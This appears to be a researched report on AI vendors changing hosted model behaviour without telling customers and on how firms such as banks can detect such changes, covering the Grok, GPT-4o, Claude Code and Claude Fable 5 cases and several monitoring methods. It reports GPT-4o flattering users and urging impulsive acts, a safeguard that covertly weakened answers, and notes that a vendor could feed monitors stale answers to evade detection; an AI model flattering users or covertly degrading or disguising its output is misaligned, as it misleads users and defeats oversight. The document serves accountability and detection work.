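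The cost of evaluating an answer can cancel out its whole benefit. In one example from Saig and colleagues, a good answer is worth 2 to the customer and costs the provider 1, but the customer must spend another 1 to find out whether it is good, which leaves no gain to share. Saig and colleagues also expect such contracts to suit organisations with enough market power to negotiate their own terms, and a mid-sized bank may not have that power.

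### What notice of a change is worth

An example with made-up figures shows why a vendor may leave out a feature that its customers want. A bank uses an assistant that the vendor updates without notice. Each year there is a 30% chance of a harmful change, which costs the bank $200,000 a week for the five weeks it takes to find and correct. If the vendor announced its changes and kept the old version available, the bank could compare the two versions and switch back within one week.

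The feature would therefore prevent four weeks of harm. That is worth 0.3 × 4 × $200,000 = $240,000 a year to the bank, before any compensation. The vendor pays the bank only $10,000 a week in service credits, so the feature would save the vendor 0.3 × 4 × $10,000 = $12,000 a year.

If the feature costs $100,000 a year to provide, the vendor will offer it only as a paid extra, even though it prevents more than twice that amount in harm. The bank would pay up to $228,000, after subtracting the credits it would no longer receive, and the vendor would accept anything above $88,000.

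Disclosure may add to a vendor's costs. Abraham and Bucknall expect vendors to resist disclosure rules because such rules increase compliance costs, expose vendors to more audits and reduce their flexibility. The feature creates $240,000 of value and costs $100,000 to provide. If disclosure costs the vendor more than another $140,000, no price is acceptable to both sides, and the vendor withholds the feature.

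Whether the feature is worth its cost also depends on how many customers would use it. If the vendor could give nine such banks the same notice and the same old version at no extra cost, it would save $108,000 in credits, enough to pay for the feature without charging anybody. A single smaller bank that lost $80,000 a week would gain at most $96,000, too little to justify the cost on its own.

Secrecy can be inefficient even when disclosure would cost the vendor a lot. If the vendor mainly fears that other customers will discover past faults and claim compensation, most of the money it would lose would go to those customers. The calculation also leaves out harm to the bank's own customers that the bank never compensates.

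### The case for vendor control

Vendors limit their customers' control partly for profit and partly so they can fix security flaws quickly. Suppose somebody discovers a phrasing that makes assistants reveal other people's account details. A vendor that controls the filter can block the phrasing for every customer at once. If each customer had to approve the fix, the slowest could stay exposed for months, and attackers would look for them.

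This argument justifies urgent fixes without customers' prior consent, but it does not justify keeping them secret afterwards, because the vendor can publish a dated notice once the fix is in place without explaining how to repeat the attack. The argument also does not cover changes that can wait, such as a new default model. Google has promised to leave its adjustable filter unchanged for released models, which suggests that a vendor can keep some parts of a system stable while it updates others.

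Many small customers also lack the staff to tune safeguards. A credit union with two IT employees will probably leave a filter at its original setting, and might do damage by changing it. The vendor sees attacks on many customers, so it can usually choose better initial settings. That is a good reason for vendors to set defaults carefully, and perhaps to keep risky settings out of the ordinary menu, but not to refuse those settings to a large bank with its own validation team.

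Another argument is that attackers can probe a safeguard they can see. Anthropic used this argument in June 2026 to explain why it had hidden one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards from users. The company said that visible safeguards take time because they must be robust, while invisible ones can be narrower and ready sooner (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). This is plausible, since somebody who sees each refusal can keep rewording a request until it passes. Anthropic still concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to show users whenever the safeguard acted.

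A vendor can tell customers that a safeguard has changed an answer without revealing its detection method. Ready (2026) complains in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that, without such notice, a developer cannot tell a confused model from a restricted one. Secrecy also makes it harder to see whom a safeguard protects. The passage Ready quotes from Anthropic's documentation linked the safeguard at issue to the company's ban on using Claude to develop competing models.

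Vendors have the strongest case for limiting customers' control over protections for the public. If an assistant helps a stranger plan an attack, the firm that deployed it may bear little of the harm, but it notices every legitimate request that the filter blocks. The customer therefore has too little reason to invest in safety, as the vendor did in the worked example. This argument has no good rebuttal for the most severe harms, and vendors are right to prevent customers from turning off protections against them.

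The same argument does not justify stopping a bank from adding stricter rules or shutting down its own assistant. It is also consistent with a log entry that names the kind of protection involved.

Finally, old versions cost money to support, because each one needs hardware, testing and security fixes even if only a few customers still use it. But some companies support old versions for longer than others. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own interface on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Replicate, another host, keeps old versions available and identifies each by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can check that it is using the one it tested.

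These examples show that longer support is feasible, but not that it would be cheap for the largest models. Vendors can reasonably set an end date and charge customers who want more time. But the expense of supporting old models does not excuse a vague description of the current one. Together AI, for instance, discloses its number formats, which does not require it to keep any old models running.

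## When have vendors changed AI behaviour without telling customers?

A vendor that controls the whole system can change it for every customer at once, and customers may hear about it late or not at all. The best-documented cases involve OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. They are well documented mostly because users complained and the vendor then explained what had happened, so changes that nobody noticed are missing from the record.

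| Product and date | What changed | Layer | Kind of change | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | An instruction to ignore some criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump | System | Unauthorised, according to xAI | Briefly |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | New training that made the model flatter users | Model | Deliberate, with an unintended effect | About five days |
| Grok, May 2025 | An instruction about South African politics | System | Unauthorised, according to xAI | Less than a day |
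| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions that came back into use | System | Fault, according to xAI | 16 hours |
| Claude Code, 4 March 2026 | Lower default reasoning effort | System | Deliberate | 34 days |
| Claude Code, 26 March 2026 | Repeated loss of earlier reasoning | System | Fault | 15 days |
| Claude Code, 16 April 2026 | An instruction to write less | System | Deliberate, with an unintended effect | 4 days |
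| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hidden weakening of some answers | System, possibly model | Deliberate | About two days |

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

By July 2023, users had been complaining for more than a month that ChatGPT was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, on the same tasks. The paper's first version, quoted in Futurism's *Model Behavior*, found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. OpenAI had already denied making GPT-4 "dumber".

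Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that the test was flawed because all 500 numbers were prime. They explain in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite" (not prime). That change alone reduced the number of right answers from 488 to 12. When they used 500 composite numbers instead, the decline disappeared, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023).

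The study also found that the models' code would run less often. *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be* points out that the researchers did not check whether the code was correct. The June version of GPT-4 tended to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running without editing, so part of the measured decline came from a change in output format. On visual puzzles, both models did slightly better in June.

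Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the models' behaviour changed and dispute only that they became less capable. That is a fair correction, but a change in behaviour can still break a business's software. A program that expects bare code will fail if the model puts formatting marks around it, even though a person could easily copy the code out. One developer, Misra, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that when a model changes unannounced, the whole application built on it "starts misbehaving". Pinning the March snapshot would have protected such an application for as long as OpenAI offered that snapshot.

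### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newly trained one under the same name. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the year after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness.

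OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a quick fix and began restoring the old version on Monday. Free users got it back first. On Tuesday, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that paying users would get it later that day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a brief fault could reach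 many of them.

OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted its release notes had said too little. Its tests before launch also missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, a small group of users liked the new version, and no test measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations.

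With a dated notice, a firm would have known when to look for changes, and with the option to stay on the old version, it could have avoided this one. A test set of factual questions would probably have missed the change, because a flattering model can get every fact right and still encourage a bank customer's plan to put all their savings into one company's shares.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

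In February 2025 an xAI employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accuse Trump or Musk, who owns xAI, of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that X users spotted the line because xAI had made the prompt public. xAI removed the line once they pointed it out, so the public prompt was an effective control here. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation.

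At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, somebody at xAI changed Grok's prompt so that it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or video games. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave Grok a photograph from a dog show, and it raised the same topic. Chatbots normally vary their answers, so Golbeck took the near-identical replies as a sign that somebody had written the response into the system.

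xAI fixed Grok the same day, but its explanation came nearly two days after the edit, according to Newsday (2025). The company called the edit unauthorised and said that it had bypassed the existing review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees could not change them without review. Publication lets a customer see an edit only after somebody has made it, so the promised checks inside xAI matter more.

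On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", without saying how. Over the weekend, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. By Tuesday Grok was praising Hitler and repeating antisemitic stereotypes, and xAI removed the instruction, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok.

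xAI later gave a different cause. Its statement, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), said that a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use. One of them told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist posts. xAI identified these lines by removing instructions and observing the effect. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot.

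Both changes may have contributed. A customer who read the published prompt could have seen the weekend's instruction, but presumably not the old lines that the code update restored. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the instructions, not the underlying model. A firm that called the model with its own instructions would therefore probably have avoided the fault, while one using the finished chatbot would have needed a way to switch it off.

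### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers. It reads and edits code, runs commands, and sends the model hidden instructions along with the user's request. Three changes to this software between the user and the model made Claude Code worse for some users in March and April 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had been slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users disagreed with the change, and Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April.

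Anthropic did disclose this change. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny) that users saw a dialog and could opt out. One user replied that they had learned of the new default only when output quality fell, and had lost perhaps a day's work. Anthropic's release notes of 4 March mention only Max and Team subscribers. But the *Changelog* (2026) shows that on 7 April Anthropic raised the default from medium to high for Enterprise customers and for people who ran Claude Code through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, so the lower setting had reached them too.

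On 26 March Anthropic made a change to save time and money when a user returned to a session idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, but because of a bug it did so again on every later turn. Without a record of why it had taken its earlier steps, Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' allowances faster, because the system could no longer reuse stored text.

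The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then made the problem hard to reproduce, and staff needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

Six days later, Anthropic told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. It had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

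Users noticed the decline before Anthropic could explain it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), they compared outputs on GitHub, X and Reddit, and a senior director at the chip maker AMD wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Many suspected Anthropic was saving computing power for other models, which it denied. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It published a full account on 23 April and reset subscribers' usage limits the same day.

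Before then, customers could have learned about the new effort default from the release notes, but not about the other two changes. The changelog entries for 10 and 16 April mention neither the fix for the lost reasoning nor the limit on length. Under Abraham and Bucknall's definition, only those two changes were silent updates.

The three changes may not explain every complaint. In another reply, Cherny told a customer that their sessions had been set to high effort throughout, but Claude had done no visible reasoning in the turns where it made things up. Cherny pointed to a feature that lets the model decide how long to think each time, and suggested turning it off while Anthropic investigated.

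A customer could have guarded against the first change by setting the effort level explicitly, since Claude Code keeps that choice from one session to the next. The other two had no such setting, but staying on an older version of Claude Code would presumably have avoided them. Since June 2026, administrators have been able to require an approved range of versions, according to Anthropic (2026). On 16 April, the same day as the length limit, Anthropic added an option to log full requests and responses. A firm that turned it on could have compared the hidden instructions before and after an update.

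Pinning the model would not have helped, because the model had not changed. Claude Code also did not always keep customers on the model they had pinned. Its 4 March release removed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for customers on Anthropic's own service, and automatically switched them to Opus 4.6 if they had pinned either model.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

In its account of the Claude Code problems, Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades its models. Less than seven weeks later, on 9 June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened some answers. The safeguard applied to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them.

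According to the original wording, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic could alter the prompt, shift the model's internal activity as it worked (known as steering), or slightly adjust its weights. The safeguard could therefore act at the system layer or the model layer, and either way the user would receive an ordinary-looking answer. Fable 5's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, visibly passed the request to a less powerful model.

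Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, which describes a new model's tests and safety measures, and critics found it there within hours. Nobody seems to have discovered it from a bad answer. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash came from open-source researchers and also from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. On 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, says that the company fixed its mistake within 48 hours.

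Anthropic had tied the safeguard to a named model and a date, so it was not a silent update in Abraham and Bucknall's sense. But as Ready complained, even a customer who had read the system card could not tell whether the safeguard had affected a particular answer.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could have a much larger share of their requests affected. If 0.1% of organisations had sent all the affected requests and an average amount of traffic overall, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to 30% of their requests. They probably sent much more traffic than average, which would make the true share lower.

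The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a more useful control. Anthropic's own applications now send flagged requests to the latest Claude Opus model and notify the user. When a flagged request comes through the programming interface, Anthropic blocks it and returns a reason with a category. The customer can write its own rule for handling blocked requests or have Anthropic pass them to another model automatically.

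Visible refusals also have drawbacks. A bank's program has to handle them, or an employee will see an error. Anthropic also warned that the safeguards might flag more harmless requests. Still, a bank can count refusals and complain about them, which it cannot do with weakened answers that look normal.

### Deliberate changes, faults and unauthorised edits

Advance notice works best for deliberate changes, because the vendor knows about them beforehand. Anthropic could have listed the length limit in its release notes, and OpenAI could have announced the GPT-4o update. Neither company expected harm, so notice would not have revealed it, but customers whose results got worse could have checked whether the decline began when the change was made.

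A vendor cannot announce a fault that it has not found. Before Anthropic discovered the bug in Claude Code, it could at most have told customers that the software would clear old reasoning once after an idle hour, which would have been wrong. Customers get more protection from moving to new versions late, after others have found the problems, than from vendor notices. But a firm that waits also gets security fixes late, and waiting only works if other firms upgrade first and find the faults.

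A customer cannot stop a vendor's employee from making an unauthorised change to a prompt, but it can ask in advance who could make such a change alone and whether the vendor would notice. In February, an xAI employee changed the prompt without asking anyone, but the company promised stricter checks only after another unauthorised edit in May.

The labels come largely from the vendors. Outsiders could see that Grok's instructions had changed, but they had only xAI's word that nobody senior had approved the edits. Anthropic says it lowered the effort setting to reduce delays, not to save computing power, and customers cannot check its motives. For a firm's own records, the dates and effects of a change are more reliable than the vendor's explanation.

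OpenAI and Anthropic both tested their changes before release, but the tests failed to catch the harm. A bank that relied on the vendor's test results instead of running its own tests would have missed the same problems. It is less clear whether the bank could have detected them from outside, since Anthropic took weeks to work out what was wrong even with full access to its own system.

### How such a change could reach a bank

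None of these accounts describes a loss at a bank or another regulated firm. The most specific harm to a user is one programmer's loss of a day's work. This is weak evidence that banks escaped harm, because the accounts concern a consumer chatbot, a social media bot and tools used mainly by developers. A bank that lost money because of a change in its AI system would also have little reason to disclose it.

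The Claude Code case is the clearest example of how a bank could be affected. If the bank's programmers were using Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, they would have had the lower effort setting until 7 April unless they had chosen another. The model version in the bank's log would have stayed the same throughout, and poor code might have reached the bank's systems if its reviewers did not catch it. Anthropic says that its programming interface was not affected, so an assistant that called Claude directly with the bank's own instructions should have behaved as before.

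The problems also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that firms use to build their own agents. Suppose a bank had used it to build an agent that collects documents for loan applications. The agent asks an applicant for a second payslip because the first doesn't match the stated income, and the applicant takes two hours to find it. In early April 2026, the agent could have resumed with the conversation intact but without its earlier reasoning about the mismatch, and accepted the new payslip without comparing the figures.

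## Can a customer detect a change from outside?

If a bank's loan agent starts accepting payslips without comparing the figures, the bank will want to know whether a vendor has changed something. It can read what the vendor has published, or test the system and compare the results with earlier ones. The bank would probably start by reading, since that takes less work.

### What the documents establish

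In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of how well outsiders can follow changes to hosted models. Its 29 questions include whether a developer keeps a changelog, how much notice it gives before retiring a model, and whether its terms allow benchmarking. They scored nine developers that sell access to their own models, and used four additional questions to score seven companies that host models.

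The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. One person assigned all the scores, and a co-author checked whether the evidence justified them. Because nobody else scored the developers independently, a gap of two or three points means little. The counts for individual properties are more useful.

| What a customer can find | Developers, out of nine |
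|---|---|
| Identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results expressed in numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Instructions for pinning a snapshot | 5 |
| Terms that allow benchmarking | 3 |
| A list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| The exact snapshot used in the safety tests | 1, in part |
| A way to confirm that the served system is the tested one | 0 |
| A usage policy tied to a model version | 0 |

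Most of the developers publish substantial safety test results but do not link them to the system that customers call. OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5, for example, gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not identify the snapshot that produced them. A customer's program calls a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, so a bank that filed those scores in its validation records could not show that they describe the model it uses.

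Anthropic comes closest to linking its published tests to the model a customer uses. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests ran on the final released snapshot, and customers can request that snapshot by name. Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit because some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest results across several internal versions, some without safeguards. This matters little to a bank, since the highest result probably overstates the danger of the released model.

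Even when a vendor names the snapshot, the customer has to trust the vendor about what is running. API responses usually include the model's name, but the vendor fills in that field. None of the nine developers offers a way to confirm that the weights, hidden instructions and filters behind an answer are the ones the customer tested.

Replicate ties each version code more closely to a model by calculating the code from the model's contents. Unlike DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat", the code cannot be moved to a different model, though the customer still has to trust Replicate to run the files that the code describes. A bank that wrote "deepseek-chat" in its list of models could not have told from the entry which release it was using on a given day.

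Changelogs give customers limited help in detecting changes. Eight of the nine developers keep one, but these mostly record launches and prices. Only two developers flag changes that affect safety, and only two publish a machine-readable log. Only Mistral includes changes to its chat application in its developer changelog.

A low score shows that a developer discloses little, not that it makes silent changes. The scorecard also covers only what outsiders could see. Meta's programming interface was open only to selected users for part of the study, which may have lowered Meta's score. Somebody has to test the system to find out what a vendor has done.

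### Terms that restrict testing

Six of the nine developers have terms that may restrict benchmarking by customers. Cohere's terms prohibit use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI do not explicitly ban benchmarking, but they place restrictions on using their services to develop competing products, which a vendor could apply to benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall count both kinds of clause as restrictions.

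A clause on competing products probably does not cover a bank that checks its own assistant, because the bank is not building a rival model. Together AI's explicit ban on "competitive analysis or benchmarking" is more of a problem, because it might cover a bank that runs the same questions through two hosts before choosing one.

Cohere discloses a good deal in other respects. It scored 22 points, a slightly larger share of the points available to it than OpenAI earned, because two questions about chat applications did not apply to it. Its customers can therefore read a lot about its models but may not be free to verify that information.

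These clauses may do banks more harm indirectly, by deterring independent testers. A group that tested a popular model every day could warn thousands of customers at once and save each of them the expense of running its own tests. The clauses are a greater risk to such a group than to a bank, because the group is more likely to publish comparisons and less likely to have a negotiated contract.

### Tracking small shifts in probability

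The obvious way to test for a change is to ask a fixed set of questions regularly and compare the scores. The DailyBench project did this for five models, four times a day, and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A bank could easily afford that for one model, but researchers who want to watch hundreds need a cheaper method. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one that costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint.

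To produce each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. A small change to the model shifts these probabilities slightly, even if the software still picks the same token. Some vendors return the probabilities of the most likely tokens on request, as logarithms called log probabilities.

The monitoring program sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities. They vary a little between identical requests, because the vendor processes each request together with other customers' requests and may send it to different hardware. The program therefore repeats the request and compares averages. For each of the m tokens it has seen, it takes the average log probability before and after, and then averages the differences:

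S = (1/m) × Σ |average before − average after|

In a made-up example, three tokens used to average −0.70, −1.20 and −2.00 and now average −0.82, −1.05 and −2.03. The differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, so S is 0.10. To judge whether normal variation could explain this, the program repeatedly pools all the readings, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S. If random splits rarely give a value as large as 0.10, the model or the equipment behind it has probably changed.

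Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five small open-weight models, altering each in 58 ways. Some alterations were as slight as one step of fine-tuning, which is further training on a single example. When they compared a reading from an altered model with one from the original, the altered model's S was higher about 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions reached 88% and cost $332 a year, assuming hourly tests at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. An earlier method that compares longer text answers reached 67% and cost $146. The new method's lead over the algebra questions could be chance, so its main advantage is its lower price.

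The researchers then checked 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They set a high threshold, counting a reading only if it exceeded the endpoint's usual level by at least twelve standard deviations. On average, each endpoint changed a little less than once a year. The rate was more than twice as high at the host Fireworks AI, while 19 endpoints at OpenAI showed no change.

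Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A host can alter how it runs these models, even though customers might expect them to be the most stable. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI would not give details, although Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. The suspected changes therefore remain unconfirmed, and their causes are unknown.

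A vendor can make this kind of monitoring impossible by not returning probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, and only 164 (23%) returned probabilities. A vendor can also restrict access later. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, so customers there could no longer ask for just one. The old minimum still applied on OpenAI's own interface.

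A vendor could also recognise a customer that sends "x" every hour and keep giving it the old answers. The researchers think this would be risky for the vendor, because its other answers would not match and being caught would hurt its reputation more than the hidden update would. That seems right for a large vendor with regulated customers, but less certain for a small host with little reputation to lose.

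### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Customers can also detect small changes from the text alone if they choose the right prompts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called B3IT, developed by some of the same researchers. It depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At a temperature of zero, the software should always pick the most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same reply.

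With some prompts, however, two tokens are so close to a tie that rounding and normal variation between requests determine which one the model returns, so the reply alternates between them. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and it then returns the same token every time. These prompts are therefore very sensitive to changes that would leave an ordinary answer unchanged.

To use the method, a customer first sends many very short prompts, three times each, and keeps those whose replies differ. On most of the commercial endpoints the researchers tried, fewer than 1,500 requests were enough to find one such prompt. The customer then sends five of these prompts 50 times each and records how often each reply appears. Each later check takes three requests per prompt, or 15 in total.

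The test needs few requests because it combines the results from five prompts. Suppose each prompt originally gave two replies equally often. If nothing has changed, the chance that three tries at one prompt all agree is 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four. The chance that this happens for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, about one in a thousand. If a change has broken all five ties, so that each prompt now gives only one reply, the three tries will agree for all five prompts every time.

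In laboratory tests on nine open-weight models, hourly checks with B3IT would have cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. At that cost, B3IT was about as accurate as log-probability tracking. The best other method that used only text output would have cost $67 a year to come close to that accuracy.

Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog supports one of these findings, since it records that on 29 January the company redirected requests for one of Mistral's models to an entirely different model. This is better evidence than the log-probability study could offer, because the vendor's own record shows that at least one detected change was real. However, customers could also have learned of that change from the changelog. The endpoints charged an average of $1.20 per million output tokens,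 so the results may not apply to the more expensive models that a bank is likely to use.

B3IT does not work on every endpoint. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found suitable prompts on at most 78%. On Amazon Bedrock, the method failed for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models because the responses leave out the model's reasoning, which includes the first token. Many current models reason before they answer, so this problem could become common where customers cannot turn the reasoning off.

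If the bank calls a model from its own program, it can use either method as long as the vendor allows the necessary settings. If it buys a finished assistant, it probably can't use either one, because the software wraps every question in a template and the bank can't set the temperature or limit the output to one token.

### Checking a reseller

Resellers offer access to many developers' models through one interface, and a dishonest reseller could advertise an expensive model but run a cheap one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test for this. The test is to ask the model to pick an item from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Every model picks some items more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model.

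The tester collects 1,000 answers to each of five prompts from a trusted source, normally the model's developer. This costs between $0.06 and $0.96, depending on the model, and the tester can reuse the results. To check a reseller, the tester sends each prompt 50 times, for a total of 250 requests, and uses a standard statistical test to compare the two patterns of answers to each prompt. The tester then combines the five results, giving most weight to the prompts with the clearest differences, so the method can detect a substitution even if the two models answer some prompts alike.

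A check costs between $0.003 and $0.048. For the four advertised models that Miao and colleagues studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time, on average across cases where the reseller served the advertised model and cases where it substituted each of 15 others. In simulations, the test could also estimate what share of requests a reseller was diverting to a cheaper model. When the true share was half, the estimate was typically off by about six percentage points.

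The test is much less reliable when the model is the expected one but its settings differ. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and added instructions, such as to answer in lowercase or in a fixed data format. With DeepSeek Flash, these instructions raised an alarm in at least 99% of checks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable, but even minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, raised alarms in up to 31% of checks.

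The bank therefore cannot take a reference from Anthropic's own interface and use it to confirm which model Salesforce is running, because Salesforce's templates would probably set off the alarm even if the model were as described. The bank could instead collect the reference from the assistant itself, on a day when the assistant was working well, and look for later differences. That would show whether something had changed, but not whether the original model was the right one. It would also work only if the credit-card assistant answered off-topic prompts, such as a request to pick a colour.

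### How many cases the bank has to check

To find out whether its assistant is giving more wrong answers than before, a bank needs somebody to check answers, because monitors like these can't detect that change. The number of answers they need to check depends on how common errors are and how small an increase the bank wants to catch.

Suppose the assistant normally gets 2% of answers wrong, and the bank wants to notice if the rate doubles to 4%. It checks one round of answers now and another round later. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise. Where p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ the new one, each round needs about

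n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With these rates, each round needs about 1,140 cases (7.84 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004). If an employee needs three minutes to check an answer, a round takes about 57 hours.

Detecting a change in a rarer error takes far more cases. Suppose the bank wants to notice a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% in the share of answers that disclose another customer's details. The rate again doubles, but each round now needs about 23,500 cases. At three minutes each, that is more than half a year's work for one employee.

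Using another AI model to check the answers would save most of this time. But if the checking model also comes from a vendor, it can change too, and the bank could mistake a stricter checker for a worse assistant. To guard against this, the bank can keep a few hundred answers that its staff have already marked and have the checker mark them each time.

The bank can also use fewer cases by asking the same questions in both rounds, because the difficulty then stays the same. If 3% of the questions went from right to wrong and 1% went from wrong to right, about 780 questions would be enough to detect the difference.

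Choosing the questions carefully helps even more. Suppose a change makes the assistant wrong about every minimum credit score, and such questions make up 0.5% of all questions. The overall error rate rises only from 2% to about 2.5%, and a random sample would need roughly 13,800 cases per round to detect that reliably. A test set with five questions about credit scores would reveal the fault at once. Random samples are still useful for finding faults that nobody thought of, so the bank needs both random and chosen questions.

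Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If each round has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the rounds are independent, a bank that tests every month has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. The bank can reduce that chance by setting a stricter limit, but each round then needs more cases to detect the same change.

Some behaviour is so rare that the bank may never encounter it. Anthropic estimated that Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A tester sampling queries at random from that traffic would need to send about 10,000 for a 95% chance of triggering the safeguard at least once, since the chance of missing it every time would be 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%. The tester might still not notice it, because the weakened answers looked normal. The safeguard also applied only to AI development, so a bank could have sent any number of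 questions about credit cards without triggering it.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic tested its models with 600 prompts about elections, half harmful and half legitimate, and reported that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them. By the same arithmetic, if the prompts had been a random sample of real use, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 0.5%.

Vendors have far more data than their customers. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, in which about 0.002% of requests, or roughly five, broke the company's election rules. A bank whose assistant handled 10,000 conversations a month would wait around five months for one event that rare. Customers depend on the vendor to look for the rarest problems and report what it finds.

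### What an alarm means

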